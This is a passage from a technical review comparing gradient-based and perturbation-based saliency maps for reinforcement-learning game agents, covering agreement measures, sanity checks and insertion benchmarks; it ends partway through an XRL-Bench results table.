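A policy with memory units can store an estimate of the ball's position from earlier frames. Suppose each new estimate is 0.9 times the previous estimate plus 0.1 times the position read from the new frame. If the memory is held fixed, the gradient with respect to the new reading is 0.1, and removing that reading changes the estimate by a tenth of the reading, so the gradient and perturbation maps are both faint at the ball. Removing the readings from ten frames in a row would remove 65% of the estimate.

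The maps agree in this example, but both understate how much the policy depends on seeing the ball. The total slope over the last ten frames is 0.65, more than six times the slope for the current frame. The maps would disagree if the researcher backpropagated into earlier frames for one map but blurred only the current frame for the other.

Real LSTM units also saturate. Their gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much new information enters the memory and how much old information remains. A gate at 0.99 responds about 25 times less to a small change in its input than a gate at 0.5. The Jacobian map can then be nearly blank at an object whose removal would shut the gate. A recurrent agent can therefore have a blank Jacobian map and a bright blur map even when its convolutional layers are not saturated.

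Saliency maps for Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent can change quickly. They showed almost no saliency on the approaching ball, but centred entirely on it once the agent had hit a shot that its opponent could not return. At that point, neither paddle could affect the outcome. Two maps from neighbouring frames, or from the same frame with different memory contents, may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the saliency method. The paper reports no matching gradient maps for these moments, so the effect of memory on the gap between methods can only be calculated.

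The memory test in the same paper is closer to a derivative than to a blur. It shrinks the memory by only 1%, so it approximates the slope in the direction of the memory's current contents. It can't show what would happen if the agent lost its memory altogether, and its results are not on the same scale as those from blurring a ball.

### How the policy was trained

Training can change what a policy depends on, which should change the Jacobian and perturbation maps in similar ways. It can also change how steeply the policy's outputs vary with its inputs without changing the agent's behaviour much, which changes only the Jacobian map.

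Beylier and colleagues found clear evidence of a change in what policies depend on. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN or its close relative QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their object saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO reached similar scores, and the networks were identical up to the output layer. The heavy reliance on bricks also appeared with gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps, so both gradient and perturbation methods would reveal it.

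The replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN reuses during training, seems to be part of the cause. Larger buffers raised the share of saliency on the bricks from roughly 25% to 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better when the researchers recoloured the bricks, which supports the maps, though each setting had only three agents. The effect on robustness was weaker for QR-DQN.

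Xing and colleagues deliberately changed the slopes to get maps that look like blur maps but can be computed as quickly as gradient maps. In the driving simulator, a camera image arrives every 0.05 seconds. A gradient map took 0.0021 seconds to compute, but a blur map took 0.97 seconds, so it described a scene about 19 frames old.

DIGR trains a new policy from scratch to imitate an existing one. It first computes blur maps for between 1,000 and 10,000 frames of the original policy and scales each map to a maximum of 1. Training then minimises the sum of two penalties. The first grows as the new policy's action probabilities depart from the original's, and the second grows with the new policy's gradient saliency at pixels where the original's blur map is at or below 0.1. The idea goes back to Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised an image classifier's gradients in regions that experts had marked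 as irrelevant.

The new policies performed about as well as the originals in Breakout, the driving task, and a small grid world where a red agent has to fetch a green object, and their gradient maps were much cleaner. In the grid world, Xing and colleagues measured saliency on the agent and its target, which they assumed were important, and on empty tiles, which they assumed were not. The table gives averages over 10,000 frames. In the last column, 1 means a perfect ranking of the pixels.

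| Map | Agent and target | Empty tiles | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 56.04 | 278.10 | 0.840 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.79 | 232.09 | 0.900 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.12 | 364.97 | 0.686 |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.84 | 35.67 | 0.993 |
| Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 83.05 | 84.76 | 0.991 |
| Blur | 86.11 | 77.81 | 0.989 |
| SARFA | 58.40 | 42.17 | 0.895 |
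| Plain gradient of the DIGR policy | 72.52 | 0.00 | 0.997 |

The comparison is biased towards DIGR, because DIGR's training penalises gradients wherever the blur map is dark, and the blur map is necessarily dark in the middle of a plain tile. The assumption about empty tiles is also questionable, since an agent that has to walk to its target might use them to find a clear path. Guided backpropagation came within 0.004 of DIGR's score without retraining.

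The two maps that DIGR brings together also explain different outputs. The blur map scores the divergence between the action probabilities before and after the blur. The gradient map multiplies the derivative of each action's probability by that probability and sums the results, which gives the derivative of half the sum of the squared probabilities. If a policy is evenly split between two actions, this derivative is zero at every pixel, even one where a change would make the policy favor one action. This difference may explain some of the original gap between the maps.

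The most informative result is that the DIGR policies withstood four kinds of adversarial attack much better than the originals in the grid world and the driving task. These attacks add small, carefully chosen changes to many pixels to make a policy act badly. Policies trained only to imitate the originals were just slightly more robust than the originals, so most of the improvement came from the gradient penalty. This makes sense because an attack that shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the worst direction changes the output by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so small slopes scattered over the background add up.

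The speckle in the original gradient maps was therefore probably more than a display problem, because it marked pixels that an attacker could exploit. The blur maps left out many of these pixels. A Jacobian map is better than a perturbation map for finding this kind of weakness, but worse for showing what happens when an object disappears.

For a DIGR policy, the gradient and blur maps match closely because of training, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that either is right. The training objective matches the new policy's gradients to the original policy's blur maps, which doesn't guarantee that the new policy's own blur maps look the same. The new policy's clean gradient map also can't replace a map of the original policy, because the new network has different gradients and responds differently to attacks.

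## Measuring how far two maps agree

Most comparisons of gradient and perturbation maps for game agents rely on visual inspection. This is unreliable because people can miss faint saliency spread across the whole screen, even when it makes up most of the map's total. A numerical measure includes this faint saliency, but the two maps must first be converted to the same form.

### Putting two maps in the same form

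Both maps must be computed for the same output and the same frames of the stack. A blur score is a squared change and has no sign, so the matching Jacobian map uses absolute derivatives. To compare signs, for instance whether an enemy raises or lowers an action's logit, gradient times input and signed occlusion scores from a black patch are a better pair, because both estimate what the pixels on the screen add to the output.

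Enlarging the blur method's 256 scores to 6,400 pixels adds no information, so it makes more sense to shrink the Jacobian map to 256 values than to compare the maps pixel by pixel. At each of the 256 positions, the researcher averages the absolute derivatives, using the same Gaussian weights as the blur mask. Taking absolute values first prevents neighbouring derivatives of opposite sign from cancelling.

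Smoothing makes almost any two maps more alike. A useful control compares the blur map of one frame with the smoothed Jacobian map of an unrelated frame, since only agreement above that level is informative about the first frame.

The blur scores also need a square root to undo the squaring. If blurring the ball changes the output by 1 and blurring the paddle changes it by 0.5, the ball has 67% of their combined saliency with the square root and 80% without it. Dividing each map by its total then makes its values sum to 1. These steps should start from the raw maps, because capping the brightest pixels for display changes the totals.

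### The disagreement problem and its measures

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often found that two methods explained the same prediction differently, and 24 said that raw scores from different methods aren't directly comparable. The interviewees considered two methods to disagree if their explanations had different top features, a different order of importance, or different directions for a feature's effect.

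Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the overlap between the *k* highest-scoring features of explanations *A* and *B*:

agreement = |top *k* of *A* ∩ top *k* of *B*| / *k*

Three stricter versions count a shared feature only if it has the same rank, the same sign, or both in the two explanations. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that have the same order in both explanations. The sixth measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is the correlation between the features' ranks in the two explanations.

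These measures can mislead when the features are pixels. Two random maps of an 80 × 80 frame would share 1% of their top 64 pixels on average, so an overlap of 20% is far above chance even though most of the top pixels differ. The overlap can also be zero when two maps place the same one-pixel ball two pixels apart, as can happen with a blur grid. Rank correlation gives the order of pixels in a nearly black background as much weight as the order of the bright ones, and in most Atari games the background fills most of the screen.

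Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves. It divides the covariance of the two maps by the product of their standard deviations, so a few very bright pixels can determine the result. Neighbouring pixels in a smooth map are strongly dependent, so a standard significance test that treats 6,400 pixels as independent observations will overstate the significance of weak correlations.

Structural similarity (SSIM), a measure from image processing, compares the maps within a small sliding window. For maps *P* and *Q*, the score in one window is

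SSIM = (2μ(*P*)μ(*Q*) + *c*₁)(2σ(*P*,*Q*) + *c*₂) / ((μ(*P*)² + μ(*Q*)² + *c*₁)(σ(*P*)² + σ(*Q*)² + *c*₂))

Here μ is the mean, σ² the variance and σ(*P*,*Q*) the covariance, and the small constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by zero. The overall score is the average over all windows. Two blank windows score 1, so two mostly black maps can score highly while marking different objects. The constants are also set for a fixed brightness range. If a map sums to 1 over the whole screen, most of its values are so small that the constants dominate the calculation and push the score towards 1. Scaling each map to a maximum of 1 and leaving out windows that are blank in both works better for this measure.

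Krishna and colleagues' results show how much the unit of comparison can matter. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both fit a model to the effects of hiding segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top segments. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The researchers suggest that disagreement depends on how finely the methods divide the image.

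But LIME and KernelSHAP are also more alike, since both hide segments, while integrated gradients estimates contributions and SmoothGrad measures sensitivity. On a dataset about criminal defendants, which had only seven features, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from one of these pairs disagreed strongly with methods from the other. Every comparison used the same number of features, so at least some of the disagreement comes from what the methods measure.

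Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective. Because training produces this agreement, it is not independent evidence, and the same was true of Xing and colleagues' retrained policies.

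### Low pixel correlation with similar object shares

Object share avoids the problem of exact pixel positions. It is the sum of the saliency on an object's pixels divided by the map's total. Suppose a frame has only 12 pixels, four each for the ball, the paddle and the background, and the two maps have these scores:

| Map | Ball | Paddle | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 6, 0, 5, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
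| Blur, after the square root | 2, 4, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The Jacobian map and the blur map each sum to 20. Pixel by pixel they seem unrelated, with a Pearson correlation of −0.01 and a rank correlation of 0.01. The two brightest pixels in one are different from the two brightest in the other. But the ball has 60% of the saliency in the Jacobian map and 55% in the blur map, the paddle has 20% and 25%, and the background has 20% in both.

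The maps agree on whether the output depends more on the ball or the paddle, but not on which edge of the ball matters. Object shares discard position within an object, which is a serious loss for something as large as the Breakout wall. Two maps could give the bricks the same share even if one marks a tunnel on the left of the wall and the other marks a few bricks on the right.

Larger objects also receive more saliency because of their size. A uniform map gives each object a share of saliency equal to its share of the area, so its area share is the natural baseline. The background should be one of the labelled regions, since leaving it out can make two maps look similar when one is mostly speckle.

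### From side-by-side pictures to numbers

Greydanus and colleagues illustrated their low opinion of Jacobian maps with a single figure, which shows Jacobian and blur maps side by side for an actor-critic network. They did not measure how far the maps agree. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they wrote that they had found gradient maps hard to interpret when viewing entire games.

A Jacobian map with half its saliency on the ball and the rest scattered over the screen would look poor, but it could still agree with the blur map on which object is most important. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless cites the judgement that Jacobian maps look poor as a reason for leaving gradient maps out when it measured the similarity of saliency maps on six Atari games.

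Guo and colleagues compared the blur maps of PPO agents with human gaze. Their agents reached situations that expert players rarely do, so they trained a separate network on eye-tracking recordings to predict where an expert would look. They used Pearson correlation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*P*), summed over all pixels

where *Q* is the gaze map and *P* the agent's map. The divergence is large if the agent's map is nearly blank where people look, but extra saliency elsewhere costs little. This suits gaze data because people can keep track of objects without looking at them. With a Jacobian map and a blur map, neither is the reference, so the researcher should compute the divergence in both directions.

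| Maps compared | Average Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Blur maps of PPO agents trained from different random seeds | 0.924 |
| Predicted gaze and recorded human gaze | 0.562 |
| Blur maps of trained agents and predicted gaze | 0.320 |
| Blur maps of untrained networks and predicted gaze | 0.170 |

Maps from untrained networks correlate somewhat, so two maps can agree for reasons unrelated to learning. The very high correlation between seeds may also be partly due to the blur method, whose scores depend on the detail in the frame. Computing the between-seed correlation for untrained networks would help to separate the blur method's effect from that of learning.

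The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. On late-game Breakout frames that the agents had never reached, the correlation between saliency and predicted gaze fell significantly, while the divergence hardly changed. Guo and colleagues suggest that saliency stayed on the ball and paddle but that the unfamiliar brick layout altered the rest of the map. They call for more controlled tests of this.

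The maps' similarity to human gaze rose with the game score during training, with an average correlation of 0.81. Both tend to rise with training time, so the correlation doesn't show that more human-like maps cause better play. Similarity to human gaze also doesn't test whether a map faithfully reflects the policy.

Guo and colleagues also used the maps to diagnose failures. Just before agents lost a life in Ms. Pac-Man, their maps were more like human gaze than usual, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the agents attended to the right objects but chose the wrong actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze, and they attributed the failures to perception. These conclusions depend on the blur maps being right, and without gradient maps for the same frames, it is hard to know whether another method would give the same diagnosis.

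### Object shares under four saliency methods

Beylier and colleagues compared gradient and perturbation methods. For their main Atari results, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on each of four games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man). They used the game's memory to locate moving objects and relevance propagation to compute each object's share of relevance.

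Every agent received the same 50 inputs, taken from games played by trained and untrained A2C agents. Each input had to show all the labelled objects without overlaps. Because the inputs were fixed, changes in the shares during training came from changes in the weights. When the researchers drew new Breakout inputs at each stage, some shares differed partway through training, but the final pattern was the same.

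Ranking the distances between all pairs of agents tests whether algorithms produce different profiles of object shares. The statistic, *R*, is 0 if agents trained with the same algorithm are no more alike than agents trained with different ones, and 1 if every same-algorithm pair is more alike than any different-algorithm pair. *R* ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man.

In Breakout, brick saliency was about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. Beylier and colleagues tested this difference by recolouring the bricks and measuring the relative change in reward. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

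This is good evidence that the difference in brick saliency reflects something the agents rely on. However, an object's share of saliency doesn't translate directly into lost reward. Bricks had a fifth of the object saliency for the A2C and PPO agents, but their colour didn't matter to either agent's reward. Both agents may still depend on where the bricks are.

On Atari, the team repeated the measurements with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blur maps, using five agents per algorithm on Breakout and Space Invaders. The table also includes their custom Pong games and a simulated arm that must press the correct one of four buttons.

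| Task | Where the methods agreed | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | DQN and QR-DQN agents had a high brick share | SmoothGrad gave A2C and PPO agents a higher brick share than the other methods did |
| Space Invaders | The shares followed a similar course during training | The sizes of the shares differed |
| Custom Pong | The same ball had the larger share | The agent's score display had a larger share with gradients, SmoothGrad and blur than with relevance propagation |
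| Simulated arm | Buttons had a larger average share if they moved during training (relevance propagation and gradients only) | The difference was statistically clear only with relevance propagation |

Beylier and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad spreads saliency from the ball or score display into the bricks. Size could also explain the result, because the full wall is far larger than the ball, paddle and score display together, so any evenly spread noise falls mostly on the bricks. In their custom Pong, doubling the size of the ball substantially raised its share of the saliency even before training.

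They suggest that saliency from the agent's paddle spills over onto Pong's score display when the paddle is near the top of the screen. Or the methods may have weighted the network's hidden units differently. Relevance propagation weighted each unit by its relevance to the output. The gradient and blur formulas have no such weighting, so a unit that responds to the score could raise the display's share of the saliency even if the output hardly depends on that unit. The squaring in the blur formula would also change the shares.

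The Pong agents' behaviour matched the preference that all four methods found. Beylier and colleagues tested 20 agents from each version of the game in 100 trials where an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents most often went for the ball with the larger share. When the second ball earned no reward, agents still sometimes went for it, which fits the saliency that remained on it.

The methods agreed about the bricks and the balls, so these behavioural tests support their shared conclusion but can't show which method is best. The agreement is also between averages, which can hide large disagreements on individual frames. For example, if the ball's share is 80% on one frame and 20% on the next in the Jacobian maps, but 20% and then 80% in the blur maps, both methods give the ball an average of 50%.

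The gradient and blur maps explained a hidden layer, which in A2C and PPO feeds both the actor and the critic. Two methods could produce matching maps for everything that layer responds to and still give different explanations of why the agent chose "up". Beylier and colleagues' results therefore support comparisons between groups of agents much better than they support reading one map on one frame.

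### Comparing both maps of one policy

No published study seems to correlate gradient maps with perturbation maps frame by frame for the same game policy. Rosynski and colleagues compared only gradient methods, and *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* covers only perturbation methods.

In the grid-world results from Xing and colleagues, the agent and its target received roughly 17% of the measured saliency in the plain gradient maps and 53% in the blur maps, assuming the reported figures are totals per frame, as seems likely. Although the gradient maps gave them a smaller share, a pixel on the agent or target still had higher saliency in those maps than one on an empty tile about 84% of the time.

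Both results can hold because the empty tiles cover much more of the screen, so faint speckle on each one adds up to a large total. Object shares count all of it, while the overlap of the brightest pixels leaves most of it out. The maps in this comparison also explained different outputs, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the saliency method.

Image classifiers provide more direct evidence. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compares methods by correlating how well their maps locate the relevant part of an image. At the network's final layer, integrated gradients, gradient times input, Grad-CAM and occlusion correlated strongly. Heavily smoothing gradient-based maps computed at the input made them agree better with Grad-CAM maps from the final layer.

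This suggests that gradient and perturbation methods can identify roughly the same important region but differ in individual pixels. Knowing the rough region may be enough for a photograph, but in an Atari game that region can contain both the ball and the paddle, and the maps may still differ on which of them determines the agent's move.

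## Testing a map against the network

Two maps can agree and both misrepresent the policy, so each map also needs testing against the network. The two standard tests are the weight-randomisation check and the insertion curve.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the weight-randomisation check for image classifiers. The researcher computes a map for the trained network on one image, replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, and recomputes the map for the same image and output. They then randomise the layer below as well, and continue downwards until no learned weights are left. After each step they compare the new map with the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the randomised layers had learned. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained.

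When a policy network's weights are randomised, the map should still be computed for the action the trained agent chose, even if the randomised network scores another action higher. In an actor-critic, randomisation should start with the layer that produces the output being explained, because new weights in the critic's output layer cannot change a map of the actor's logits.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and by structural similarity. They also correlated histograms of oriented gradients, which record edge directions in each small patch of a map. They ran the check on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

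Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the maps after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute scores. For signed scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

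The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the image. This is a bigger problem in games with black backgrounds. Suppose 2% of a screen's pixels are white, the rest are black, and the gradient at each pixel is drawn independently from a normal distribution. Two gradient-times-input maps made from unrelated gradients then have a Pearson correlation of 0.63 if we compare their absolute values, and 0 if we keep the signs. Both maps put all their saliency on the game's objects, so even a random policy's map would look like a sensible explanation.

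A researcher can avoid this by leaving out the multiplication when running the check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) did so for integrated gradients and several related methods, and the resulting maps responded to the new weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that layer-wise relevance propagation, the main method of Beylier and colleagues, also kept the outline of a bird after several stages. A modified version of the method removed much of the outline.

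Even a plain gradient map of a random, untrained network can show the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that applies one small filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The derivative at a pixel depends on which of the nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the edges show up in the map.

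They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Plain gradient maps changed substantially, while guided backpropagation maps changed but still marked plausible parts of the image. An agent that learns from rewards has no labels to shuffle, though one could shuffle the expert's moves for an agent that learns by imitation.

### Did the test images cause the failures?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the failures may come from the images. For example, a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. If a random network and the trained network both respond mostly to the digit, even a good method will produce similar maps for both. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests.

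They therefore built tasks in which the trained network has to ignore something conspicuous. In one, each picture showed a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape. In a second task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test, as did the plain gradient. It highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks but both photographs for an untrained network.

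Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to rank methods. Their evidence is mostly example maps, whereas Adebayo and colleagues also measured similarity. But the examples still show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, so its failure on ordinary photographs isn't decisive.

Passing the check is also weak evidence. In the one-pixel example, guided backpropagation gave the white ball a score of 4 in one network and 0 in another, although the two networks compute the same logit. This would pass the check because the scores depend on the weights, even though the difference between them has nothing to do with the policy's behaviour.

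Game screens can have the same confounding. In Pong, a trained policy may well use the ball and both paddles, and a random network may respond to them because they stand out, as Beylier and colleagues' untrained agents did to the displayed scores. If a Pong map changes little when the network is randomised, the cause could be either the method or the screen.

The check is most informative on frames that contain something conspicuous that the policy has no reason to use, such as the random hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues gave their control agents. If those pixels are dark in the trained policy's map but highlighted in the randomised network's map, learning has changed the map.

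### Perturbation maps under the same check

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, by Huber, Limmer and André, applied the check to perturbation methods. They knew of no earlier work that compared such methods this way, for any kind of network. They trained one DQN agent on each of four games: Breakout and Space Invaders, which DQN plays very well, and Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, which it plays badly. They tested occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME on 1,000 frames per agent.

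They used the same three kinds of similarity measure as Adebayo and colleagues. They compared each new map with both the original and the original multiplied by −1, and kept the higher similarity, so that a map that had only changed sign would not count as different. They also adjusted the measures until pairs of random maps scored close to zero.

Most of the methods depended clearly on the learned weights. Huber and colleagues consider the results comparable to those of the best gradient methods in Adebayo and colleagues' tests, though those tests used different networks and images. LIME's maps changed by two of the three measures, but their edge histograms stayed similar at every stage, probably because LIME divides each frame into the same segments regardless of the weights.

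Randomising the output layer barely changed the blur maps, which is a serious weakness because that layer turns the network's internal features into action values. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action's Q-value, instead of all the Q-values together, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

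A short calculation suggests why. Suppose blurring a region changes the last hidden layer by a vector *h*, and *W* is the matrix of output weights. The Q-values then change by *Wh*, and the blur score is half the squared length of *Wh*. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², and there are *n* actions, the score averages ½*n*σ² times the squared length of *h*. Averaged over random weights, the map therefore shows how strongly each region affects the hidden layer. A map of one action's signed change has no pattern shared across draws, because new weights can reverse the sign for any region.

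But the modified version changed two things. The original formula squares the changes and sums them over all actions, while the replacement uses one action and keeps the sign. Some of the improvement could come from keeping the sign, as it did for gradient times input. Running the check on the squared change in only the chosen action's Q-value would separate the two effects. Either way, the result is another reason not to use the all-logits score to explain a single move.

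### Revealing the pixels in order of saliency

The insertion test checks how well a map ranks the pixels, since a map can depend on every layer and still rank them badly. The researcher covers the whole frame with a fill, such as black, and runs the policy. They then repeatedly uncover the most salient pixels still covered and rerun the policy, until the whole frame is visible. The insertion curve plots the output at each step. If the map ranks the pixels that support the output highest, the curve rises early and the area under it is large.

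Deletion instead starts from the intact frame and covers the most salient pixels first, so a good map gives a small area. Huber and colleagues left deletion out because they considered it too similar to how perturbation maps are made.

Each step uncovered 84 pixels of their 84 × 84 frames, about 1.2% of the screen. They used two fills, black and uniform random noise, and measured two outputs, so each map had four scores. The first output was the chosen action's Q-value, which they used to measure how well the map finds what matters for the state value. The second was the advantage, which is that Q-value minus the average over all actions. They also scored random maps, which rank the pixels arbitrarily.

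The Q-values needed scaling because some Ms. Pac-Man frames had values around 1 and others around 50. Huber and colleagues divided each curve by the Q-value of the intact frame, so that all the curves ended at 1. They also tried scaling every curve to run from 0 to 1, but this made the scores vary greatly. The agents sometimes valued a fully covered frame more highly than the intact one, and the scaling then turned the curve upside down. Huber and colleagues left the advantage unscaled.

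Whether the saliency scores are signed strongly affects the result. Suppose that, on a black screen, the ball adds 2 to an output, the paddle adds 1 and an enemy subtracts 1.5, so the intact frame gives 1.5. With a signed map, the ball is revealed first, then the paddle, then the enemy. The output goes 0, 2, 3, 1.5 and averages 1.63. An unsigned map ranks the enemy second, so the output goes 0, 2, 0.5, 1.5 and averages only 1, even though the enemy does have a larger effect than the paddle.

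Absolute-value Jacobian maps and blur maps both have this disadvantage. A fairer version for unsigned maps measures how close the output is to its value on the intact frame, so an overshoot counts against the map as much as a shortfall.

### What the Atari benchmark found

No method did well on all four scores. The table gives the highest score in each test and the score of the random maps.

| Game | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
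|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (random 0.53) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | Random 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | Random 0.89 |

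With the black fill, the best maps clearly beat the random ones in every game. SARFA had the highest advantage score in three games and came second to a version of LIME in Breakout. This makes sense because SARFA scores what is specific to the chosen action. Occlusion did well on Q-values, which it measures.

With the noise fill, the saliency methods often lose their lead over random maps. In Space Invaders, random maps had the highest advantage score, at 0.89, effectively tied with two versions of LIME at 0.87. The scores for the random maps had a standard deviation of 4.2 across the 1,000 frames, so their average would have a standard error of about 0.13 even if the frames were independent, and frames from the same game usually aren't. This test could not distinguish any of the methods in the main table from chance.

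The Q-value scores above 1 are also strange. The curves end at 1, so a score of 3.08 implies that partly revealed frames had, on average, about three times the Q-value of the intact frame. Revealing harmful objects last can make the Q-value overshoot, as in the enemy example. The network may also overestimate the value of unfamiliar screens, and a small Q-value for the intact frame exaggerates any overshoot. In any of these cases, a higher score does not mean that the map restored the policy's real output sooner.

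Another reason for caution is that Huber and colleagues chose each method's settings by trying 4,918 combinations on a few frames and keeping those that scored best on this same insertion test, within a time limit. They had a good reason, since the usual alternative is to adjust the settings until the maps look right. But because of this tuning, each method may do better on the insertion test than it would on a different measure of fidelity.

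### Tests that favour their own fill

In the main comparison, the occlusion maps used black patches. On Ms. Pac-Man Q-values, they scored 3.08 when the test also used black but only 0.54 when it used noise, below the random maps' 0.85. When Huber and colleagues made occlusion maps with grey patches instead, the result reversed.

| Map of the Ms. Pac-Man Q-value | Black test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|
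| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Random | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Grey probably suits the noise test because uniform noise is mid-grey on average. SARFA behaved similarly. When it used blur instead of black, its advantage score on Ms. Pac-Man rose from −0.74 to 1.12 in the noise test but fell from 1.70 to 0.23 in the black test, even though blur is supposed to be a more neutral fill.

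The black insertion test is partly circular for a map made with black patches. The map ranks regions by how much the output changes when they are blacked out, and the test measures how the output changes as they are restored, so the test partly repeats the measurement used to make the map.

This can also bias a comparison between perturbation and gradient maps. Suppose an output is the sum of contributions from the ball and the paddle. The ball's contribution reaches its maximum of 2 once the ball is at least mid-grey, and the paddle's equals its brightness, from 0 to 1. Both objects are white, so the output is 3. The table gives the average output over the three points of the insertion curve: nothing revealed, one object revealed, and both revealed.

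| Map | Ball | Paddle | Black test | Mid-grey test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black occlusion | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| Mid-grey occlusion | 0 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.83 |
| Jacobian | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.83 |

All three maps are accurate for what they measure. The black test ranks the black-occlusion map first, and the grey test ranks it last. A researcher who ran only the black test would conclude that perturbation was more faithful than the Jacobian, but the black-occlusion map ranks first there because it measures the same thing as the test. Integrated gradients from a black baseline would have the same advantage, since its scores here are also 2 and 1.

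A circular test can favour gradient maps too. If the test changes a pixel very slightly, the output changes by roughly its slope with respect to that pixel times the size of the change, and the Jacobian map gives exactly those slopes.

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), Zuo, Khan and colleagues extend the idea behind the insertion test by training maps to satisfy it. They introduce VisionMask, a separate network that learns to draw a mask for each action. Training favours masks that lead the agent to its chosen action when only the marked pixels are visible, and that leave it undecided when only the rest are. The researchers fill the hidden areas with the game's background because this worked best in their trials.

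The VisionMask paper reports better fidelity than five other methods across six environments, including Super Mario Bros, a driving simulation and the 3D game VizDoom. But an insertion test with the same background fill would measure almost exactly what VisionMask's training optimises. None of the five other methods produces gradient maps, so the results don't show how gradient and perturbation maps compare. The paper also fairly criticises ordinary perturbation maps for not showing which combination of regions is enough to produce the action.

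### A benchmark that includes both families

Huber and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include gradient maps either. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) scores both families on DQN agents for Breakout and Pong. Its two perturbation methods are the blur method and SARFA. The other three methods use a backward pass: integrated gradients; GradientSHAP, which combines integrated gradients with Shapley values from game theory; and DeepSHAP, which passes contributions back through the layers. The comparison doesn't include a plain Jacobian map or a random baseline.

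Two of the tests set pixels to zero and record how often the agent still chooses the same action. The action should change when important pixels are zeroed but not when unimportant ones are. The other two add a little random noise to the pixels and record how much the prediction changes. Each result is the area under the curve as the number of altered pixels varies. The table gives Breakout first and Pong second.

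| Method | Important pixels zeroed (lower is better) | Unimportant pixels zeroed (higher is better) | Noise on important pixels (higher is better) | Noise on unimportant pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.162 / 0.111 | 0.630 / 0.160 | 1.748 / 2.271 | 0.347 / 0.699 |
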